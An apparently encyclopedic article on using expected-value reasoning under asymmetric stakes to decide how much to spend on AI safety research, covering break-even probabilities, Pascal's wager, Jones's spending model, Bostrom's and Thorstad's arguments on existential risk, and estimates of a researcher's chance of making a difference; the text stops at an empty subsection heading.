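# Expected-value reasoning under asymmetric stakes in allocating safety research

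## Background: the payoff matrix and the break-even probability

Expected-value reasoning is a method for choosing between actions whose results are uncertain. For each action, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the action with the largest sum. Safety researchers can use this method to decide which possible dangers to study first. The stakes are asymmetric when wrongly ignoring a danger does far more harm than wrongly working on it. A danger that most experts consider unlikely may then still deserve effort, sometimes more than likelier dangers get. This matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, because researchers there disagree about how dangerous the technology is and cannot study every possible failure at once.

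### Credence, odds and expected value

A hypothesis here is a claim about the world that determines which research turns out to be useful, such as "Ordinary testing will reveal this system's faults." A person's credence in a hypothesis is the probability she assigns to it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The odds of a hypothesis are the credence in it divided by the credence in its negation, so a credence of 0.2 means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Prior odds are the odds before anyone has done the research.

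A payoff matrix is a table with actions as rows, hypotheses as columns, and the value of each combination in the cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks the chance of rain is 0.6 and must decide whether to carry an umbrella.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
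| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it is worth 5 whether or not it rains, so she should take it. Now suppose she minds getting wet less: wet is worth 2, dry with an umbrella 4, and dry without one 8. She still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it 4, so she should leave it. The calculation therefore depends on the differences in value between outcomes as well as their order, and the case for working on unlikely dangers rests entirely on one of those differences being very large.

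### Deriving the break-even probability

Suppose a research team can spend a year working on hypothesis H or doing something else. If H is true, the year on H is better than the alternative by an amount b. If H is false, it is worse by an amount c. Setting the value of the alternative at zero in both columns gives this matrix:

| | H true (p) | H false (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Work on H | b | −c |
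| Do something else | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of working on H is p × b − (1 − p) × c. The work is worth doing when this exceeds zero, that is, when

p × b > (1 − p) × c.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × b gives the condition in terms of odds:

p / (1 − p) > c / b.

Solving for p instead gives the break-even probability:

p > c / (b + c).

The bottom row is zero because payoffs are measured relative to the alternative project, which may itself be valuable. Suppose the other project is worth 1 unit whether or not H is true, while the work on H is worth 101 units if H is true and nothing if it is false. The 101 units are the stake of H, the difference in value between solving and not solving the problem that H describes. Subtracting the value of the other project in each column gives b = 100 and c = 1, so the break-even probability is 1/101, or about 1 percent. At a credence of 5 percent,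 the expected value of the work on H exceeds that of the other project by 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 1 = 4.05 units. At a credence of 0.5 percent, it falls short by about half a unit.

| Ratio of b to c | Break-even odds | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 100 to 1 | 1 to 100 | about 1% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 | about 0.1% |

Once b is much larger than c, multiplying b by ten divides the break-even probability by roughly ten.

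The same formula appears in medicine as the threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates this model, by Pauker and Kassirer, for a physician who must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing whether the patient has the disease. If B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one, the physician should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), which is c/(b + c) with b = B and c = H. Clinicians have not widely adopted the model, partly because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those used in practice. It does partly describe how they decide, though. In *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014), 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, responded to case descriptions, and fewer chose to treat as the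 ratio of benefit to harm fell. A model that combined calculation with intuition and regret matched their answers better than the formula alone.

Users of weather forecasts work with a variant called the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to Ångström in 1922. A person can pay a cost C to protect against bad weather, or risk a loss L. She pays C whether or not the bad weather comes, so protecting is worthwhile when p exceeds C/L. This threshold is equal to c/(b + c), because the net gain from protecting is b = L − C if bad weather comes, and the cost is c = C if it doesn't.

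### Pascal's wager and the difference between dominance and expectation

The form of the argument goes back to the French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), who made it in the unfinished notes of his *Pensées*. He argued that believing in God is the best bet for someone who cannot know whether God exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Ian Hacking described the argument as "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory".

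Pascal's first argument relies on dominance. One action dominates another when it is better in every column of the matrix or, in a weaker version, better in at least one column and worse in none. Pascal claims that the believer gains everything if God exists and loses nothing if God does not. If that were right, nobody would need to estimate a probability, beyond granting that God might exist. But Pascal imagines an opponent who replies that he may be wagering too much. A religious life requires sacrifices, and once the matrix includes them, the unbeliever does better if God does not exist. Neither action dominates any longer, so the argument needs probabilities.

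Research is nearly always in this second position, because time spent on H can't be spent on other work. An exception might be a testing tool that is worth building for its everyday uses even if H is false. If it beats the alternative on those uses alone, c is negative and the team can skip the dispute about how likely H is. When c is positive, working on H doesn't dominate the alternative, however large the ratio of stakes.

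Pascal answers his opponent with an argument from expectation. He first assumes even odds. A player who stakes one life for a half chance of winning three can expect one and a half, and would be foolish to refuse. He then argues that the odds need not be even, because the prize is an eternity of happiness, which he treats as infinite. An infinite prize multiplied by any positive finite probability is still infinite, so it outweighs any finite cost. In the notation above, the break-even probability c/(b + c) approaches zero as b grows without limit.

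The notes also contain a general rule for how much a gambler should stake, which is the closest Pascal comes to the formula for research. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* reconstructs the rule, the stake divided by the net gain equals the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing when the price is fair. If c is the stake, b is the net gain, and p is the chance of winning, this is the break-even condition c/b = p/(1 − p).

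Arguments for safety research can take the form of Pascal's wager but use a finite payoff. When b is finite, the break-even probability is above zero, so a hypothesis can be too unlikely to justify any work. Some objections to the wager still apply. The many-gods objection is that a rival god might reward the opposite choice, and a similar objection arises whenever an action could backfire. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises a payoff that is finite but large enough to outweigh its tiny probability.

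### Why maximize expected value

One defence of the rule is based on long-run averages. By the laws of large numbers, someone who takes the same gamble many times will almost certainly average close to its expected value per round. This is a good reason for casinos and insurers to use the rule, but a weaker one for people making a choice only once. A field that misjudges an irreversible danger can't average out the mistake over later rounds.

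The other defence does not depend on repetition. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered a person choosing between lotteries, each of which yields certain prizes with certain probabilities. They laid down four conditions, or axioms, on her preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out as follows:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
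- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good in her eyes as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does so after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if she maximizes the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, just as they differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Calling one outcome a hundred times as good as another is therefore meaningless. The ratio of b to c is still meaningful because b and c are both differences in utility between outcomes, and changing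 the zero point or unit doesn't affect the ratio of two differences.

Not everyone accepts the axioms. The usual argument for transitivity is that a person with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that leaves her where she began, but with less money. Independence is harder to defend, since many people knowingly violate it in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, and they do not seem irrational. Continuity matters most when the stakes are asymmetric. It implies that however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be worth taking. Many people say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars, yet they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) still calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but names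 four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

Someone who accepts all four axioms still needs more than the theorem to reach a conclusion about research. The theorem starts from lotteries with stated probabilities, but a researcher isn't given the probability of H. Leonard Savage filled this gap in 1954 with axioms under which a person's preferences reveal her credences as well as her utilities. A second gap is that utility in these theorems represents preference, which need not rise in proportion to money or lives. Daniel Bernoulli remarked in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper could not. Similarly, a person can satisfy every axiom and still regard a disaster with a hundred times as many victims as less than a hundred times as bad. Anyone who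 sets b at a hundred times c because a hundred times as many people are at risk is therefore adding a moral premise that the axioms don't supply.

### Three hypotheses

In an invented example, a research group has one year to spend on the safety of a new AI system, and exactly one of three hypotheses about the system is true. Under A, routine testing catches the system's faults. Under B, faults appear only once the system is in use. Under C, they appear only when correction is no longer possible. The group's credences in A, B and C are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the stakes are 1, 4 and 40. Work aimed at the wrong hypothesis achieves nothing.

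| | A true (0.70) | B true (0.25) | C true (0.05) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Work on B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Work on C | 0 | 0 | 40 | 2 |

C is the least likely hypothesis but has the largest product, because it is one fourteenth as likely as A and its stake is forty times as large. A group that follows this calculation has a 95 percent chance of spending its year on a problem that does not exist. C's lead over B is also not very secure. The two would tie if the credence in C were 0.025 instead of 0.05, with the difference going to A, or if the stake of C were 20.

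### Assumptions behind the matrix

The entry of 40 is correct only if a year's work on C would solve the whole problem when C is true. The zeros are correct only if misdirected work is wasted but harmless, and some of those cells might need a negative number. The table also describes a single group making a single choice. Nobody else is working on C, and the group cannot split its year or run a small test before committing. The medical version shares the restriction on testing, since Djulbegovic and colleagues apply the threshold to a physician who has no further diagnostic test available.

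Their paper also identifies a less obvious condition, that the probabilities and the values must be independent of each other. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding a new clot, which is also the event that treatment should prevent. A calculation that treats the clot as both the disease and the bad outcome counts it twice. Researchers can make the same mistake if they choose "This system will cause a disaster" as H, because successful work makes that less likely to be true. A better H is "Faults appear only when correction is no longer possible", so long as it describes the system as it stands before the work begins.

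Finally, the values 0.05 and 40 in the matrix are guesses, though they look like measurements. C comes first only if their product is greater than 1.

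## How large the stakes are

Economists can roughly estimate the stakes of a danger that could kill everyone from what people already pay to avoid small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and US government agencies use figures of about $10 million or more when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

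*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this price to human extinction. Existential risk also includes the risk of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, but Jones, a Stanford economist, models only extinction. At $10 million per life, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is twenty years away, the payment is roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

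Neither figure takes account of whether the money would achieve anything. Jones therefore builds a model that does.

### Jones's model

The model has one period of T years, at the end of which AI may or may not cause extinction. Society has an income y, which it divides between consumption c and spending on safety x. It chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, subject to c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption during the period, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after society has spent x, V is the utility of life afterwards, and β discounts that later utility to the present. Spending more reduces consumption now but lowers the probability of extinction. V includes only the remaining lives of people already alive.

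At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good in either use. This is the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V.

The left side is the utility lost by not consuming that dollar. The right side is the reduction in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the future. To solve the equation, Jones needs a formula for how risk responds to spending, and he assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−αNx).

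With no spending, the risk is δ0. With unlimited spending it falls to (1 − φ)δ0, so φ is the fraction of the risk that money can remove. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α determines how quickly the removable part shrinks. Returns diminish, because each extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever removable risk is left. Putting the slope of this function into the first-order condition gives

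exp(αNx) = αNφδ0 · βV/u′(c).

Jones sets δ0 at 1 percent, φ at one half and T at ten years. To set α, he assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a fraction ξ = 1/2 of the removable risk, which gives αN = −T ln(1 − ξ), or about 6.9. The $10 million value of a life is about 180 times annual consumption per person. In ten years, a typical 40-year-old will have used up a quarter of her remaining years. Adjusting for that and discounting by 1 percent a year lowers the multiple to about 120. He also assumes that halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to her.

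With these numbers, and with s as the share of GDP spent on safety, the condition becomes exp(6.9s) = 4.2(1 − s)². Both sides equal about 3 when s is 0.158, so the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
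| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |

Halving the risk has the same effect on how much society should spend as halving the value of a life, because the two enter the equation only as a product. Society should spend the most when spending is moderately effective. It should spend less if money does little to reduce the risk, because the return is small, and also if money reduces the risk very effectively, because a smaller sum achieves most of the possible reduction.

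Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values to allow for uncertainty about all of these inputs. The initial risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and φ from 0 to 1. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. These figures come from the March 2025 version, and his August 2025 slides repeat them. The abstract of his later chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considered.

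### When the best amount is zero

Society should spend nothing if even the first dollar does more good as consumption. Jones writes this condition approximately as

ξT × WTP < 1,

where WTP is what society would be willing to pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's GDP. At the baseline, WTP is 0.6 and ξT is 5, so the product is 3 and spending is worthwhile. If ξ or φ were a fifth as large, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. The same happens if the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

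The approximation understates αN a little. With the exact value, the baseline product is 4.2, so the best amount to spend reaches zero when the initial risk falls to about 0.24 percent. This is the model's version of the break-even probability, and it exists because the first dollar has only a limited effect in Jones's formula. Someone who thinks the first few million dollars would be far more productive than the rest would need a different formula, which would rarely make the best amount exactly zero.

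The threshold in the simulations is sharp. The best share of GDP to spend on safety was between zero and 1 percent in fewer than 2 percent of the runs. If two people disagree moderately about how well safety spending works, one could therefore favor spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year and the other nothing.

### A problem with the units

Jones's headline figures are hard to reconcile with the prices he starts from. In the baseline case in his August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs about $86,000. The first dollars spent do better than the average, but each still buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so by an ordinary cost-benefit test society should spend nothing at the baseline.

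The discrepancy seems to come from the units. Jones calculates α with an income of 1 standing for ten years of GDP, but he values a life at 180 times a single year's consumption. In ten-year units the multiple would be 18. Because risk and the value of life enter only as a product, dividing the value by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. On this reading, 15.8 percent of GDP is the right answer for an initial risk of 10 percent, and 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent. The break-even risk would rise to about 2.4 percent, and many more of the simulations would end at zero.

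Large spending can still be justified, but only with a higher credence in extinction than Jones's baseline, which some experts have. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, warns that such answers are sensitive to framing and that critics have accused the survey's organizers of favouring one side.

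Jones also gives a rougher estimate that does not depend on the exponential formula. If spending 1 percent more on safety lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level, the best share of GDP to spend on safety is about 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. In consistent units this is 0.18 percent, still more than $50 billion a year for the United States. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions the first 0.01, and neither he nor Jones has data to settle it. He also doubts that safety spending is a separate choice from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies develop AI.

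### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The stake also depends on what people would gain if the technology worked. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what probability of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth from 1.75 percent a year to 30 percent. They give the planner the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

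where C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level and θ measures risk aversion. At θ = 1 the function becomes a logarithm, and utility keeps rising with consumption without any limit. Above 1, it can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), so past a certain point more wealth adds almost nothing.

With a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner would accept a 45 percent chance of extinction at θ = 1, but only 0.28 percent at θ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent at θ = 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most empirical estimates support. They conclude that society should not develop such AI unless it is almost completely safe.

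The 0.28 percent depends heavily on the level of today's consumption, which their results imply they set at about 47,000 times subsistence. At θ = 1.5, people at that level already have 99.5 percent of the maximum possible utility, so growth can add almost nothing. If today's consumption were 100 times subsistence instead, the same formulas would give a tolerable risk of about 6 percent. The original setting also implies that one extra year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones values a person's entire remaining life at $10 million, or 180 years of consumption, a figure he takes from government practice. His figure is the better guide to what people would give up for safety, because it reflects choices they make.

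Growiec and Prettner calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe if nobody could stop its development. Even at θ = 1, she would give up 87.5 percent every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This figure measures the value of complete safety. It is not a recommended budget, because it doesn't account for whether any research programme could deliver even a small part of that safety.

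### Catastrophe prevention as ordinary public spending

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend much more on specific measures to prevent catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate the risk at about 1.85 percent per decade, based on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. By that estimate, an American alive today has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times her chance of dying in a car accident.

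Their measures include vaccine development, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and AI safety research. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

- If at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people die, each American's chance of being among them is at least 5/9, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
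- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, the total is $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the life-years saved, worth roughly $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the test even if only their interests count. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

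Most of the assumptions are deliberately cautious. The exception is the estimate of 0.1 percentage points, for which the only support given is that it seems plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. The package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so the estimate has some room for error, but not much.

The argument looks stronger for AI alone, because Shulman and Thornley allot at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. At their cautious prices, that sum breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord's estimate of AI risk, 10 percent per century, is about 1 percent per decade, so the money would need to remove roughly one part in 700 of that risk. If the risk is a hundredth of Ord's estimate, the money would need to remove about a seventh of it, which is much harder to believe.

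### Actual spending on safety

The available totals for AI safety spending are old. In their April 2026 revision, Growiec and Prettner still use an estimate of about $50 million for work on catastrophic AI risks in 2020 and a count of about 400 people working on AI alignment in 2022, though they acknowledge that the number of people has since risen. Totals also depend on what counts as safety work, since a company may need the same research to make its product reliable.

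The recommended amounts are far larger. Gilson (2026), writing for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones says in his slides that $100 billion is straightforward to justify, and his rough estimate, in consistent units, is more than $50 billion. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package comes to about $1 billion a year. If spending has grown twentyfold since 2020, it has reached only about $1 billion a year.

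The old data therefore matter less than the disagreement between the recommendations, which differ by a factor of about 300. Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of a list of measures that a government could start now. Jones asks what share of its income a society should spend on the problem, assuming that useful work remains available at that scale. One percent of GDP would be about as much as the US was investing in AI when Lashkari wrote, and he cites an estimate that the US spends between 0.6 and 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting climate change. Large stakes show that more money would be worthwhile if it worked, but not how much the field could use.

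### Counting future generations

Jones's baseline counts only people who are already alive, as does the strictest version of Shulman and Thornley's test. Growiec and Prettner count later generations, but their discount rate of 3 percent gives little weight to anyone living more than a century from now. When Jones adds a future population the size of the present one and values each life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old today, the best share rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. He considers this quite limited altruism, and other authors assume much more.

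The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known calculations. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he supposed that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years. With lives of about a century, that makes 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, would save an expected 100 million of them. If people settle other star systems and run minds on computers, his estimate rises to 10^52 lives. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he had already argued from such numbers that safety matters more than speed. Each century of delay in settling the nearby galaxies might mean 10^38 fewer lives. But those galaxies will last for billions of years, so lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

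The calculation depends on the moral premise that it is a great loss if happy people never come to exist, which many people reject. Shulman and Thornley add that the argument would justify too much in public policy. If extinction is that bad, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut Social Security and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave. No democracy would keep such a policy for long. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much and that voters could accept it. Another problem is that, with 10^52 lives at stake, even absurdly small probabilities can dominate a decision. This is especially serious when value has no upper bound.

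### Thorstad's objection

Bostrom's number also relies on an empirical premise, that humanity will survive long enough for those people to live. The philosopher David Thorstad tests this with a simple model that, according to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Ord and Adamczewski originally developed. Suppose each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and every century carries the same extinction risk r. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

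v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Now suppose that safety work removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. Every term in the sum contains that chance once, so the new total is

v(1 − r + fr)/r.

Subtracting the old total leaves v × fr/r, which equals f × v because the risk r cancels out. A higher r means there is more risk to remove now, but also that humanity will probably not last long afterwards, and these two effects offset each other exactly.

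At a risk of 20 percent per century, for example, the future is worth 4v. Eliminating this century's risk raises that to 5v, a gain of one century's value. This benefit is large, but it is comparable to those Shulman and Thornley count and far smaller than 10^16 lives. Thorstad (2022) concludes in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that believing the current risk to be high does not support placing a high value on reducing it.

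Removing a fixed amount of risk can be worth less when the danger is greater. Removing one percentage point eliminates a twentieth of a 20 percent risk, which is worth 0.05v, but all of a 1 percent risk, which is worth v. This result depends on each century having equal value. If each century were worth v more than the last, the gain would be f × v/r, which is five times as large at a risk of 20 percent but still far from astronomical.

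Thorstad makes a related point in a later paper, which the post *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* summarizes. A billion years is 10 million centuries, and the risks in all of them accumulate. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long, the risk must average less than about two in a million per century. If the risk stays at the levels that worry safety researchers, no improvement confined to this century could achieve even Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point (10^−8).

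### A time of perils

The larger figure returns if the danger is temporary. In general, removing a fraction f of this century's risk r is worth f × r × W, where W is the expected value of everything that follows from surviving the century, including the century itself. When the risk is the same forever, W is v/r and r cancels. Suppose instead that the risk is r for n centuries, counting this one, and q in every century after that. Then

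W = v[1 − (1 − r)^n]/r + (1 − r)^(n−1) × v(1 − q)/q.

The first part is the value of the dangerous centuries, and the second is the value of the safe ones multiplied by the chance of reaching them. If q is small, the second part can be enormous. The table shows the value of removing a fraction f of this century's risk when r is 20 percent.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
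|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 × fv | 2,000 × fv |
| 2 centuries | 16 × fv | 1,600 × fv |
| 10 centuries | 3.6 × fv | 269 × fv |
| 20 centuries | 1.3 × fv | 30 × fv |
| 50 centuries | 1.0 × fv | 1.0 × fv |

The dangerous period must therefore be short and the later risk very low. Even a fall from 20 percent to 1 percent would multiply the value by at most 20. Thorstad considers several changes to the simple model. He thinks a time of perils is the most promising one for someone who believes both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value, but he doubts that the facts support it.

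Economists have offered one reason to expect the risk to fall. As people become richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they devote more of their income to safety. Growiec and Prettner describe models by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which the risk rises with economic growth and later declines for this reason. In one version, however, humanity escapes extinction only if the share of output it withholds from consumption for safety approaches 100 percent fast enough. Competing countries may fail to meet this condition.

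A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that 10^20 people should be harder to wipe out than 10^10, since each group among them will try to survive. This argument works if the groups' fates are independent, as they might be if an asteroid struck one of many inhabited planets, but it works less well for a hostile AI system that could travel wherever people do.

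The most direct argument for a low q is that if the main danger is a single transition to machines more capable than people, a civilization that comes through it safely may not face the same danger again, and its machines might help control other threats. Natural risks are consistent with a low q. Growiec and Prettner cite an expected lifespan for humanity of at least a few hundred thousand years if nature were the only threat, which means a risk of a few hundredths of a percent per century or less. But a low q also requires that no later technology is comparably dangerous over thousands of centuries, and nobody has evidence about that. Growiec and Prettner also point out that AI that is safe at first could become dangerous later if its goals are fixed and circumstances change.

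The possibility of a time of perils can affect a person's calculation even if she thinks it unlikely. If she assigns a credence of 1 percent to the most favourable case in the table and 99 percent to constant risk, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth about 21 × fv, and nearly all of that value comes from the favourable case.

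## The chance that the work makes a difference

Whether a researcher should work on a hypothesis depends on how likely her work is to solve the problem, as well as on the stake. In the example of the three hypotheses, the entry of 40 for hypothesis C was based on the assumption that a year's work would solve the whole problem if C were true. If the work has only a 5 percent chance of doing so, the entry falls from 40 to 2, and the expected value of working on C falls from 2 to 0.1. If the entries for A and B stay the same, C drops from first place to last.

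### Three probabilities

People often run together three probabilities that a researcher needs to estimate separately:

- p, her credence that the hypothesis is true;
- s, the probability that people can solve the problem in time, if the hypothesis is true;
- m, the probability that her particular work turns failure into success, if the problem is solvable.

The chance that the work makes a difference is p × s × m. If S is the stake and the work costs c whether or not the hypothesis is true, the work is worth doing when

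p × s × m × S > c.

The last probability, m, is the chance of success with the work minus the chance of success without it. It is small if other people would solve the problem anyway, and negative if the work is more likely to do harm than good.

A researcher may therefore have a negligible chance of averting a catastrophe even when it is likely. Suppose a researcher is choosing between two dangers with equal stakes. Experts think the first is very likely, but hardly anyone believes it can be stopped, and thousands of people are already trying. The second is unlikely but looks solvable, and few people work on it.

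| | p | s | m | Chance of making a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely danger | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 in 1.25 million |
| Unlikely danger | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |

The likely danger is 40 times as probable, but her chance of averting it is 125 times smaller.

Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, lists four ways the problem of AI safety could turn out. Extra work matters mainly if the problem is a close call. If the fears rest on a misunderstanding, there is nothing to solve. If the problem is fairly easy, somebody will solve it anyway, and if it is almost impossible, everyone will probably fail.

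A simple model gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose the probability of success, q, depends on the gap between the progress a that researchers have made and the difficulty D of the problem:

q = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − D))).

The effect of a little more progress is the slope of this curve:

dq/da = q(1 − q).

The slope is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely, and about 0.01 when the chance of success is either 1 percent or 99 percent. The same progress therefore does about 25 times as much good in the middle as at either end. Someone who is fairly confident that things will go well should look hard at scenarios that are worse than she expects, while someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain should look at better ones. Both still have to multiply the slope by each scenario's probability. Nobody has measured the curve for AI safety, and a problem that needs one decisive insight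 might not follow it at all.

### Is AI safety research a Pascalian bet?

Critics sometimes dismiss AI safety research as a Pascal's mugging, a tiny chance of a vast payoff. Wiblin replies that most people in the field think their chance of affecting the outcome is low but real, like that of an extra researcher looking for a cure for malaria. He illustrates this with the beliefs that such a person might hold:

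- There is a 10 percent chance that people will build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than they are, within 100 years.
- There is a 30 percent chance that the safety problem can be solved if people work on it harder and earlier.
- Five suitable people who spend their careers on it would raise the odds of solving it by 1 percent of that 30 percent, or 0.3 percentage points.

Multiplying 10 percent by 0.3 percentage points gives the team a 0.03 percent chance of making the difference. Each member's share is 0.006 percent, or about 1 in 17,000. Wiblin doesn't claim that these numbers are right. He accepts that a critic may find them far too optimistic, but says the critic should then argue about the numbers.

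These figures now look optimistic. Wiblin checked his third figure by noting that five people would increase the effort at the time by a fifth, which implies a field of about 25. Growiec and Prettner put the field at about 400 people in 2022. If a researcher's influence depends on her share of the field, a field sixteen times as large lowers her chance of making a difference to about 1 in 270,000.

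The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give a more cautious estimate, which Thorstad quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) on his blog, Reflective Altruism. They suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Suppose a researcher costs $200,000 a year for forty years, or $8 million, and that the chance is proportional to spending. Her career would then have about a 1 in 12.5 million chance of averting the catastrophe, 1/750 of Wiblin's figure. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, she would still save 640 lives in expectation, not counting future generations.

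#### One-in-a-million risks

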